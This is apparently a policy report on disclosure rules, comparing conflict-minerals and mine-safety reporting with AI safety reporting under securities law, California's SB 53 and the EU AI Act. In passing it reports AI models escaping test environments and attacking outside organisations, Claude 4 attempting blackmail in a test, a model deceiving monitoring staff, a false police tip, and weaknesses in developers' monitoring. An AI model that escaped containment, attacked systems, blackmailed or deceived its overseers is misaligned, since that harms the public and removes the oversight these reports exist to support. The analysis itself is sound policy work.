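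Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths near mines that the policy affected with deaths elsewhere, before and after 2010. They estimated that the policy raised infant mortality near those mines from 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births, probably because families could afford less health care.

However, the Congolese president also banned mining in three eastern provinces for about six months, starting in September 2010, two months after Congress passed the act. GAO and several of the academics used the ban to decide which territories the law had affected most, so they cannot fully separate the effects of the ban from those of the law. The earliest harm also came before any company had filed a report, when buyers were already leaving the region. Baik and colleagues studied the years when companies were filing reports, and theirs is the most favorable result for the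 three traceable minerals.

In a 2020 study, households in areas where minerals were tagged and traced reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers than households elsewhere, but they did not feel safer. Such gains can be lost. UN investigators reported in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups widely interfered with mining.

The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made changes that did not materially affect its results. Experts told GAO they had never expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, because armed groups also tax roads, crops and households. Together, the studies give strong reason to doubt that the law made the region safer. It is less clear from them how much of the harm came from companies' reports and how much from the ban and the buyers' withdrawal.

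### The 2017 relaxation and the case for repeal

In April 2017, after a court had struck down the part of the rule on conflict-free labels, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the due diligence step and its report. Companies still had to inquire into their minerals' country of origin and file Form SD. The relaxation was meant to be temporary, but it still applied in May 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

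GAO estimates that 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 still carried out due diligence, which one industry representative attributed to pressure from customers and fear of losing business. But some companies apparently concluded that nobody would punish them for not filing. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. The decline began before 2017, and mergers and companies going private also contributed.

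A company needs an independent audit only if it chooses to describe its products as conflict free. Seven of the 1,017 filers in 2023 submitted one. Congress told the Commerce Department to assess the accuracy of these audits. The department reviewed some of them but never produced the assessment plan that GAO requested in 2016, and it reported no further progress in February 2026.

In June 2026 two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the duty. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, without producing reliable information about armed groups. That estimate dates from 2015 and is well below the $3 billion to $4 billion in initial costs that the SEC forecast, according to Burton. It is still a large sum for reports in which most companies say they do not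 know where the minerals came from.

The letter also argues that the rule created an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one, with American companies leaving the region to Chinese competitors. The phrase comes from 2015 testimony by Rwanda's mining minister, who was not a neutral source, since Rwanda has historically been the main exporter of tin, tantalum and tungsten smuggled out of the DRC. But Bloem's figures on lost mining jobs support the same concern. If a company only has to report where its minerals come from, the easiest way to avoid trouble is to buy them elsewhere.

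### Model developers as the smelters of AI

A few developers train the general-purpose models that thousands of applications use. CSIS counts about 18 models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the choke point may be even narrower than the smelters. If each developer filled in one standard document about its tests and known failures, every application maker could use it and pass the relevant parts to its customers. Hospitals and banks would not have to send questionnaires up the supply chain, where each supplier might misunderstand them.

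Developers should also find it easier to answer than smelters do, because they ran the tests themselves, while smelters have to trust paperwork from distant mines. Training data is the exception, because developers collect text and images from millions of sources and mix them in training, much as a smelter mixes ore. They may be unable to say afterwards where a particular ability or flaw came from.

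The comparison is also weaker because a developer can at any time change a model that customers use over the internet. A tin ingot does not change after the smelter sells it, so an annual audit can remain useful for months. But a hospital might rely on a report about a model's January version without knowing that it is using the March version. Developers would need to name the version each report covers and update the report after each important change.

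Mineral and AI supply chains also differ in where harm occurs. Armed groups hurt people near the mine, before the metal reaches the smelter, so buyers need information from upstream. AI systems mostly cause harm downstream, after an application maker has added its own instructions and data. A model that is safe for drafting emails may be dangerous when a clinic uses it to suggest drug doses. The developer can't test for every use, so companies using the model would have to report failures to the developer.

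The experience with gold suggests that disclosure rules could lead buyers to switch suppliers. If the best-known developers had to disclose their test results and others did not, some application makers might move to open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify these models, and the modified versions may never have been tested. Cautious buyers might instead drop small developers that couldn't afford the paperwork, much as companies stopped buying from central Africa. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, but both are more likely if the duty covers only some suppliers.

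### What developers must already tell their customers

The EU AI Act has the clearest duty of this kind. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for connecting it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not specifically include safety test results.

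The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Developers that have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice must also answer application makers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

In the hospital example, the software company would be entitled to this documentation if it sold its product in the EU, but the hospital would not be, because it only uses the finished product. The developer would have to revise the documentation if the update made it inaccurate, but the Act sets no deadline for warning the software company that the model has changed.

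Users get more information under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to assess loan applicants. The provider must give a bank using such a system instructions that state the system's accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks. The provider must also have a written agreement with its own suppliers about the information it needs from them. A bank that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending.

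American law requires developers to tell their customers less. Customers can read the transparency reports that developers publish under California's SB 53. Since January 2026, a separate California law has also required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. But SB 53 does not require a developer to tell its customers about a critical safety incident, even if they are using the model involved.

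Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to requiring developers to warn customers. A developer that learned its high-risk system had caused discrimination, or probably had, would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and every company known to be using the system. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

Where the law doesn't require such notices, customers can ask for them in their contracts. Company representatives told GAO that the largest buyers of minerals have the purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate. A national bank can probably get a model developer to promise advance warning in the same way, but a small hospital will usually have to accept the standard terms.

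## Enforcement and checking of reports

If a listed developer's model breaks out of a test environment, the consequences for the company depend on what it says, when it says it, and which law applies. It could say nothing. It could warn investors that its models might one day escape, which is a half-truth because one already has. It could falsely claim that no model has ever escaped, or it could report the escape accurately but two months late.

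| Failure | Can investors sue under Rule 10b-5? | Can the SEC act? | Can California seek a fine under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | Yes, if a rule required the information | Yes, if the company owed a document or an incident report |
| Half-truth | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is materially misleading about catastrophic risk |
| False statement | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is materially false about catastrophic risk |
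| Late report | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

### What investors can sue over

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's main rule against fraud. It covers false statements of material fact, and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. An investor who sues must also prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled people and that this caused a loss. The rule applies to private companies too, so it already covers what OpenAI tells its investors. The SEC can enforce the rule without proving a loss, and it can use other provisions that require only negligence.

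Investors have the most trouble suing when a company says nothing about a risk. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. A UN agency had adopted a limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, far below what this oil usually contains, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. Its share price fell 41% after it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage. Investors argued that Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which covers known trends, had required Macquarie to warn them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that even if an omission violates Item 303, investors can sue over it under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it made something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still punish the omission itself.

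A developer that has never described how it contains its models is therefore less exposed to shareholder lawsuits than one that has described its containment and left out a failure. But few developers could stay completely silent. A plaintiff's lawyer could compare many statements in Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors with what the company knew.

Enforcement against late reports falls mostly to the SEC. When it created the Form 8-K item for cyberattacks, it shielded companies from Rule 10b-5 claims based only on a failure to file on time. But the SEC can still penalize long delays. In 2018 it fined Altaba, formerly Yahoo, $35 million because Yahoo had waited almost two years to tell investors that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts.

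### Stricter rules for a prospectus

Errors in a registration statement are riskier for a company than errors in its later reports. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if the statement misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules required, even if the company acted in good faith. Directors and the banks that sell the shares, unlike the company, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

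Someone who bought at $80 in the offering and sold at $60 could claim up to $20 a share, unless the company proved that something else caused the fall. The investor must sue within three years of the offering and show that the shares came from it. Tracing the shares becomes difficult once insiders start selling other shares on the same market.

Forecasts also get less protection in an initial public offering. A 1995 law protects forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false, but the law excludes initial public offerings. If Anthropic predicted that its safeguards would keep pace with its models, the law could protect that prediction in its first Form 10-K but not in its prospectus. A similar defense that courts had already developed for well-hedged forecasts still applies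 to initial offerings, which narrows the difference. Neither defense covers statements about what has already happened.

Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A developer that called a risk low without disclosing that its own staff distrusted the tests might be liable under this rule.

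### Risks described as hypothetical

In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let investors sue in 2021. The court reasoned that a warning can mislead if it describes a risk as a possibility when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

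The SEC used the same reasoning against Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019. Facebook had told investors that others might misuse its users' data when it already knew that a researcher had sold such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Investors also sued, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without a ruling. The appeals courts therefore still disagree about whether a company misleads investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The Sixth Circuit has treated risk factors as warnings about the future that imply little about the past.

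These cases are relevant to Anthropic's warning that future models might show behavior resembling blackmail, which it gave after Claude 4 had already attempted blackmail in a test. An investor would probably struggle to win such a case. Anthropic had published the test result in 2025, so the market already had the information, and a test that harmed nobody may not be material. The case would be much stronger if a model had escaped, the company had not disclosed it, and customers later left because of the escape.

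### The SEC's AI cases

The SEC's AI cases mostly concern "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much the company uses it. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes most of the early cases. The consultancy StoneTurn adds the case against Presto Automation, which had been listed on Nasdaq.

| Defendant | Year | What the SEC said was false | Result |
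|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | 2024 | It used AI to predict which companies would succeed | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty |
| Former head of Kubient | 2024 | Its AI had detected advertising fraud in real data | One year and one day in prison, in a parallel criminal case |
| Presto | 2025 | Its own AI took restaurant orders with little human help | Settled without a fine |
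| Founder of Nate | 2025 | Its app completed purchases without people | Awaiting trial as of June 2026 |
| GenesisAI and its founder | 2026 | It had customers waiting and well-founded revenue forecasts | Founder to pay about $109,000 |

Nate had raised more than $40 million. According to prosecutors, its automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. Quinn Emanuel considers the Nate case the first such case heading for trial, so it may show how far the SEC's theory extends. GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, and the SEC accused it only of negligence (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

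The other cases from 2026 look like ordinary investment scams that used AI to attract investors. In May the SEC sued a Texas trader over a $12.3 million scheme involving fake AI trading bots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026). In September it sued two sets of companies, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Cryptoaiml claimed its AI trading signals were 98% accurate but made no trades, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). The SEC says that scheme took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors (Romero, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, 2026).

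The SEC has rarely brought AI-related cases against large companies in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 23 AI-related cases there since 2000, of which only three were against public companies, all of them small. The count leaves out cases that the SEC settled through its own administrative process, such as those against Delphia and Presto.

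Private investors sue larger companies. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. All 15 relied on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the basis for Rule 10b-5, and only one also relied on section 11 of the Securities Act. They made up 13% of the main category of securities class actions but 73% of the fall in market value that Cornerstone associates with all such suits.

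That count includes disputes about data centers and hardware, and it doesn't separate complaints that a company exaggerated what its AI can do from complaints that it hid dangers. In a typical complaint, described in the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026), investors allege that Tempus, a medical AI company, overstated the value of its contracts and the extent of its AI capabilities.

### Cases about understated danger

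None of these SEC cases accuses a company of hiding how dangerous its AI was, partly because false claims about capability are easier to prove. Investigators can count how many orders Nate's software completed, but they can't easily disprove a low estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Investors also lose money directly when a product doesn't work, whereas a dangerous product may sell well. The SEC also currently seems more interested in the finances of AI than in its dangers. National Law Review links the SEC enforcement director's October warning to companies' huge AI spending and whether they can expect profits from it.

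The SEC could still apply its usual theory to a developer that exaggerated its safeguards. The closest precedent for a misleading AI incident report, though, is probably a case brought under other laws against Cruise, a driverless car subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the federal road safety regulator about the collision but left out the dragging. It paid the regulator $1.5 million in 2024, and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. Prosecutors could prove the omission because there was video of the crash.

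In another case from 2024, the attorney general of Texas accused Pieces Technologies of understating how often its software made serious errors when summarizing hospital patients' records. The company had advertised an error rate of less than one in 100,000. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

Florida's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is broader. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida sued in June 2026 over deceptive practices toward the public, so it does not have to show that investors lost money.

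### Penalties under the AI laws

Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. New York's maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

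Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Suppose its safety framework requires a test that would delay a new model by a day. If the model would raise revenue by slightly more than 1%, the delay would cost the company about $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for skipping the test. The expected fine would be lower, because the violation might not be discovered.

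The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the same rate of revenue, 3% would be about $980 million, or 11 days' income. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the cap is lower for a fast-growing company. The European Commission can also fine a company up to this limit for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

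A company's total penalty under California's SB 53 could exceed $1 million if it committed several violations, but the law does not explain how to count them. A false statement that stays on a website for 100 days might count as one violation or a hundred. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, point out that the state's false advertising law may also apply to published safety frameworks. Penalties under that law and the state's unfair competition law are only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count very many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations. A developer that misleads millions of users could therefore face a much larger penalty under these older laws than under SB 53.

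### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied. The dispute was partly over the framework's wording, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce an investigation.

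After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena lets the state demand facts that SB 53 does not require a company to report.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state argues this conduct created a public nuisance and broke the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends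 on whether the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the state's emergency office had said it did not.

European enforcement is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had attacked outside organizations, whether any of the attacks had affected European companies, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Both replied by November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing the replies on December 6.

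Because the models escaped during tests, the companies' best defense may be that the AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act supports that reading, since it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise from development. If the exemption did cover internal tests, a company could avoid penalties for some of its most dangerous work.

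### Auditing safety claims

Fines deter false reporting only if somebody can detect it. For company accounts, this is mainly an independent auditor's job. The auditor checks samples of transactions against contracts and bank records, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow published accounting standards. A federal board inspects the audit firms, and investors can sue an auditor over accounts it approved in a registration statement. The chief executive and finance chief must also personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

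Auditors read the parts of an annual report outside the accounts, including the risk factors, mainly to see whether they contradict the accounts. If a developer told investors that it tested every model for biological risks, the auditor would not normally look for the test results.

An auditor of AI safety would also have less evidence than a financial auditor, who can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements. Some safety claims are easy to check, such as whether a company ran a test before a release or restricted access to a model's weights. Others require a judgment about the risk itself. For example, no equivalent of a bank statement exists for checking a claim that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, and experts disagree about which tests would settle the matter.

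METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows what an outside assessment can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

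A simple verdict of "low risk, confirmed" would have left out most of this. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic follows the same procedures. The review also found a problem that a reader of the public report could not have found, which is a good reason to give reviewers unredacted documents. But SB 53 did not require the review, and another developer could choose a less critical reviewer or none.

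California enacted laws on AI auditors and verifiers in September 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2027. Rules about who may audit can reduce conflicts of interest, which are a serious problem when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing had the same problem, and Congress created a board to inspect audit firms after Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, collapsed in 2001. But even independent safety auditors would lack an agreed standard to check a company against.

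### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who knows that a report is missing. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers with power to act, but not to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it, as Kumayama and colleagues explain. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

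The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A sales engineer who learned that a model had deceived a customer's monitoring staff might not qualify, and a contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. It helps less when the danger is real but no law required the company to report it.

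Under securities law, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and its highest fine for a single violation would not exceed that threshold. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed terms that barred departing staff from criticizing it.

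Whistleblowing also depends on a person noticing the problem. People will become less likely to notice as AI does more of the developers' work, because thousands of agents can act without anyone reading most of their output. Nobody at Anthropic knew about Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police for two months, so no employee could have reported it during that time.

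## Whether reporting changes conduct: the evidence from mine safety

Accurate reporting doesn't necessarily change a company's conduct. The closest available test of whether safety reports to investors improve safety is section 1503 of Dodd-Frank, on mine safety. It covers dangers in workplaces that the companies run themselves, unlike the sections on extraction payments and conflict minerals.

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia complained that companies did not have to disclose their safety records publicly, and he got section 1503 added to the Dodd-Frank bill to require that disclosure in SEC filings. But the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had been publishing those records on its website since 2000. The law therefore revealed almost nothing new,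 so researchers could study the effect of repeating public information in SEC filings.

### What mine owners must report

SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) put two duties into the agency's rules. Registrants must include their safety records in every Form 10-K and 10-Q, and they must file a Form 8-K after the gravest orders. The regular reports must give, for each US mine:

- the number of citations for violations that could contribute significantly to a hazard;
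- the number of more serious findings, such as flagrant violations and imminent danger orders;
- the total penalties that MSHA has proposed;
- the number of deaths;
- pending legal cases over safety.

A company must report every such event, however small, separately for each mine, according to Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014). It must include citations that it is contesting or that MSHA has since dropped, though it can explain their status. The list of required disclosures does not include nonfatal injuries.

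MSHA issues an imminent danger order when a condition could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can fix it. Miners must then leave the affected area, and a US registrant that receives the order has four business days to file a Form 8-K with the order's date and type and the mine's name and location. A registrant has the same deadline to file if MSHA notifies it of a pattern of violations.

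The conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway reported that its Bridger underground coal mine received 47 serious citations, one imminent danger order and $219,000 in proposed penalties in 2014. The penalties were far too small to be financially material to Berkshire. To connect the mine to Berkshire using MSHA's website alone, an investor would have had to find out that the Bridger Coal Company was two-thirds owned by PacifiCorp, which belonged to Berkshire's energy subsidiary.

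### Comparing mines with and without the duty

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC registrants with mines owned by other companies. MSHA inspected both groups under the same safety law and published their records, but only the registrants' records also appeared in SEC filings.

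The February 2016 draft of *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* uses data from 2002 to 2013. Its analysis of citations covers 2,726 registrants' mines and 23,533 others. The statistical model gives each mine its own baseline, because some mines are always more dangerous than others, and adjusts for each year, because mining as a whole was getting safer. Any remaining change at registrants' mines after the law took effect is the estimated effect of the filings.

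If injuries fell by 20% at registrants' mines and by 8% at the others, registrants' mines would now have 80 injuries for every 100 before the law, compared with 92 if they had followed the same trend as the other mines. The estimated effect of the filings would be a 13% fall in injuries.

In the draft, injuries fell by an estimated 13%, and other versions of the calculation gave between 12% and 16%. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11%. The researchers counted only injuries that killed a miner, caused permanent disability or kept someone off work for at least a week. Registrants' mines averaged 1.45 of these injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. At a mine with 500 workers, a 13% fall would mean about one fewer serious injury a year.

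The published version also found that citations, injuries and productivity fell. Another draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that citations and injuries fell by about 10%, so the main result does not depend on one version of the analysis.

The safety gains came with lower productivity. At registrants' coal mines, coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1% relative to other coal mines. The researchers assumed a wage of $25 an hour, output of four tons an hour and a price of $50 a ton, so labor costs 12.5% of revenue and 7.1% of that is about 0.9% of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where three of the researchers worked, gives 0.9% as the loss of productivity, which makes the cost to mines look much smaller than the draft's estimate.

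Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the benefits exceeded the cost, and research on a related question suggests they may not have. After a mining disaster, other mines in the same state become safer but produce less, and *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* estimates that the lost output is worth 2.51 times the gain in safety. That estimate depends on the monetary value given to a life, and mines may respond differently to a filing than to a nearby disaster.

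### What else could explain the result

Congress passed section 1503 because of the Upper Big Branch disaster, and disasters make mines safer even without a new law. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18–80% in the second year after a disaster. The comparison between listed and private companies' mines is still sound if Upper Big Branch frightened all owners equally, because both groups would have improved. However, directors of listed companies may have been more alarmed, because Massey Energy, which owned the mine, was also listed.

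Christensen and colleagues tested this with an earlier disaster. In January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine, also in West Virginia, led Congress to pass a safety law that applied to all mines. Newspaper coverage and internet searches about mine safety jumped, as they did in 2010, but mines owned by registrants changed no more than other mines. This is good evidence against the idea that listed companies react more strongly to disasters. It also suggests that the result is unlikely to have arisen because registrants owned more mines near the disaster.

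The test cannot rule out that other events in 2010 contributed to the improvement. For example, MSHA began extra inspections of mines with poor records that year, which could account for some of the improvement if registrants owned more of those mines. Measuring citations per inspection hour corrects for the number of inspections, but not for managers taking more care because they expect to be inspected.

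The evidence gave little support to several other explanations. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends before the law, and comparing only mines of similar size and type made little difference to the results. The timing did not match the financial crisis. Registrants did not sell their most-cited mines to private owners more often than before. They became slightly more likely than other owners to close their most injury-prone mines, but that is itself a change in conduct.

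Inspectors might also have gone easier on registrants, knowing that a serious citation would now appear in a filing. If they had been recording serious violations as minor ones, minor citations should have risen, but they fell too. Serious citations fell somewhat more, so inspectors may have occasionally downgraded violations, but the difference could be due to chance.

Hidden injuries are harder to rule out, because the study's figures for non-fatal injuries come from mine operators' own reports to MSHA. The researchers left out minor injuries, which workers may conceal to keep a safety bonus, and they note that failing to report an injury can lead to prison. Hiding a non-fatal injury would not directly improve a company's SEC filings, which omit such injuries, though it might avoid an inspection. The study found no sign that registrants hid serious injuries.

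### Why a filing might make a mine safer

Pressure from investors is the most obvious explanation. If the share price falls when a company reports a dangerous mine, managers who own shares lose money and directors ask questions. The draft examined 206 Form 8-K filings about mine safety and measured how the companies' shares moved relative to the market over two days.

| Filings | Average change in share price |
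|---|---|
| All | −0.41% |
| About coal mines | −0.77% |
| About other mines | −0.14% (could be chance) |
| A company's first, if it filed more than once | −2.02% |
| The same companies' later filings | −0.55% |

For a company worth $5 billion, a fall of 0.41% is about $20 million, far more than most mines pay in penalties. The larger fall after a first filing suggests that investors had not known about the danger. The comparison with the period before the law supports this. When an imminent danger order appeared only on MSHA's website, share prices barely moved over the next five days. Once companies also had to file a Form 8-K, share prices fell by an average of 0.7%.

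Before the law, mutual funds already reduced their holdings in a company slightly more in quarters when it received an imminent danger order, and after the law this extra reduction more than doubled. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut their holdings by about 16% more than other funds did. But these funds together owned only 0.3% of the average company, too little to have much effect on the share price.

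Most of these results are near the threshold of statistical significance, and three quarters of the companies never filed such a Form 8-K. Later research further weakens the investor explanation. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen, 2020) found no market reaction to the safety tables in coal companies' regular reports or to most accidents that killed one miner, and only limited evidence of a reaction to accidents with several deaths. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* (Awuah-Offei, 2020), a case study of one mining company, also found no significant reaction to the company's regular reports.

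These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a Form 8-K arrives within days and concerns one serious order, while a quarterly table contains old information and is published alongside the company's earnings. But nearly all the citations that companies must disclose appear only in the tables in their regular reports. If investors ignore those tables, their reactions are unlikely to fully explain why citations fell.

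Managers' attention could explain the rest. Someone at headquarters has to compile the table every quarter, and the chief executive has to certify the report that contains it. An executive who had never looked at a particular mine's record would now see it alongside the records of the company's other mines, and could compare it with competitors' filings. Christensen and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it directly. Research on pollution provides better evidence. Tomar (2021) found that US factories cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after they had to start publishing them in 2010, apparently because managers could now see how their factories compared with similar ones.

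A bad record can also embarrass a company. Journalists accounted for about a quarter of the downloads of mine safety 8-Ks and financial firms for about half. Press coverage of some citations rose substantially after the law. Johnson (2020) found that when the US workplace safety regulator sent local newspapers press releases about one company's violations, other companies nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. Those companies may have feared bad publicity or realized that inspectors were active in the area.

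Section 1503 supplemented enforcement by MSHA, which could inspect mines, fine their operators and stop work. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* found that injuries fell by 20% after MSHA cited a flagrant violation, one of its most serious findings. The 13% drop associated with the SEC filings is surprisingly large by comparison, since the filings only repeated what MSHA had already published.

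### Whether the result carries over to AI

*Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the mine study applies to other disclosures in SEC filings. How far it applies to AI safety depends on several conditions that mines meet and AI developers mostly do not.

Independent inspectors from MSHA must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. A mining company therefore reports what the inspectors found, and a reader can check the report. Crowell & Moring describe a case in which SEC staff asked a company why a penalty in its table was smaller than the one on MSHA's website. California's SB 53 provides for no inspections, so a developer reports only its own findings about itself. Illinois will require annual audits from 2027, but these are a much weaker check than regular inspections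 against detailed federal standards.

This affects incentives as well as accuracy. Suppose two developers each have models that escape from test environments 80 times in a year. One monitors all its tests and finds all 80 escapes, while the other monitors a tenth and finds eight. If both had to publish their totals, the careful developer would look ten times as dangerous, and the easiest way for it to improve its record would be to monitor less. A mine cannot reduce its citations this way, because it does not decide how closely MSHA inspects it. An AI law could lessen the problem by requiring developers to report how much they monitored, or by having outsiders do some of the monitoring.

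Mine safety violations can also be counted. Federal standards specify how a mine must support its roof or ventilate its tunnels, and an inspector can record each failure to meet them. No comparable set of standards exists for training a frontier model. Unauthorized access to another organization's systems is easy enough to count, but applying SB 53's test of increased catastrophic risk requires judgment.

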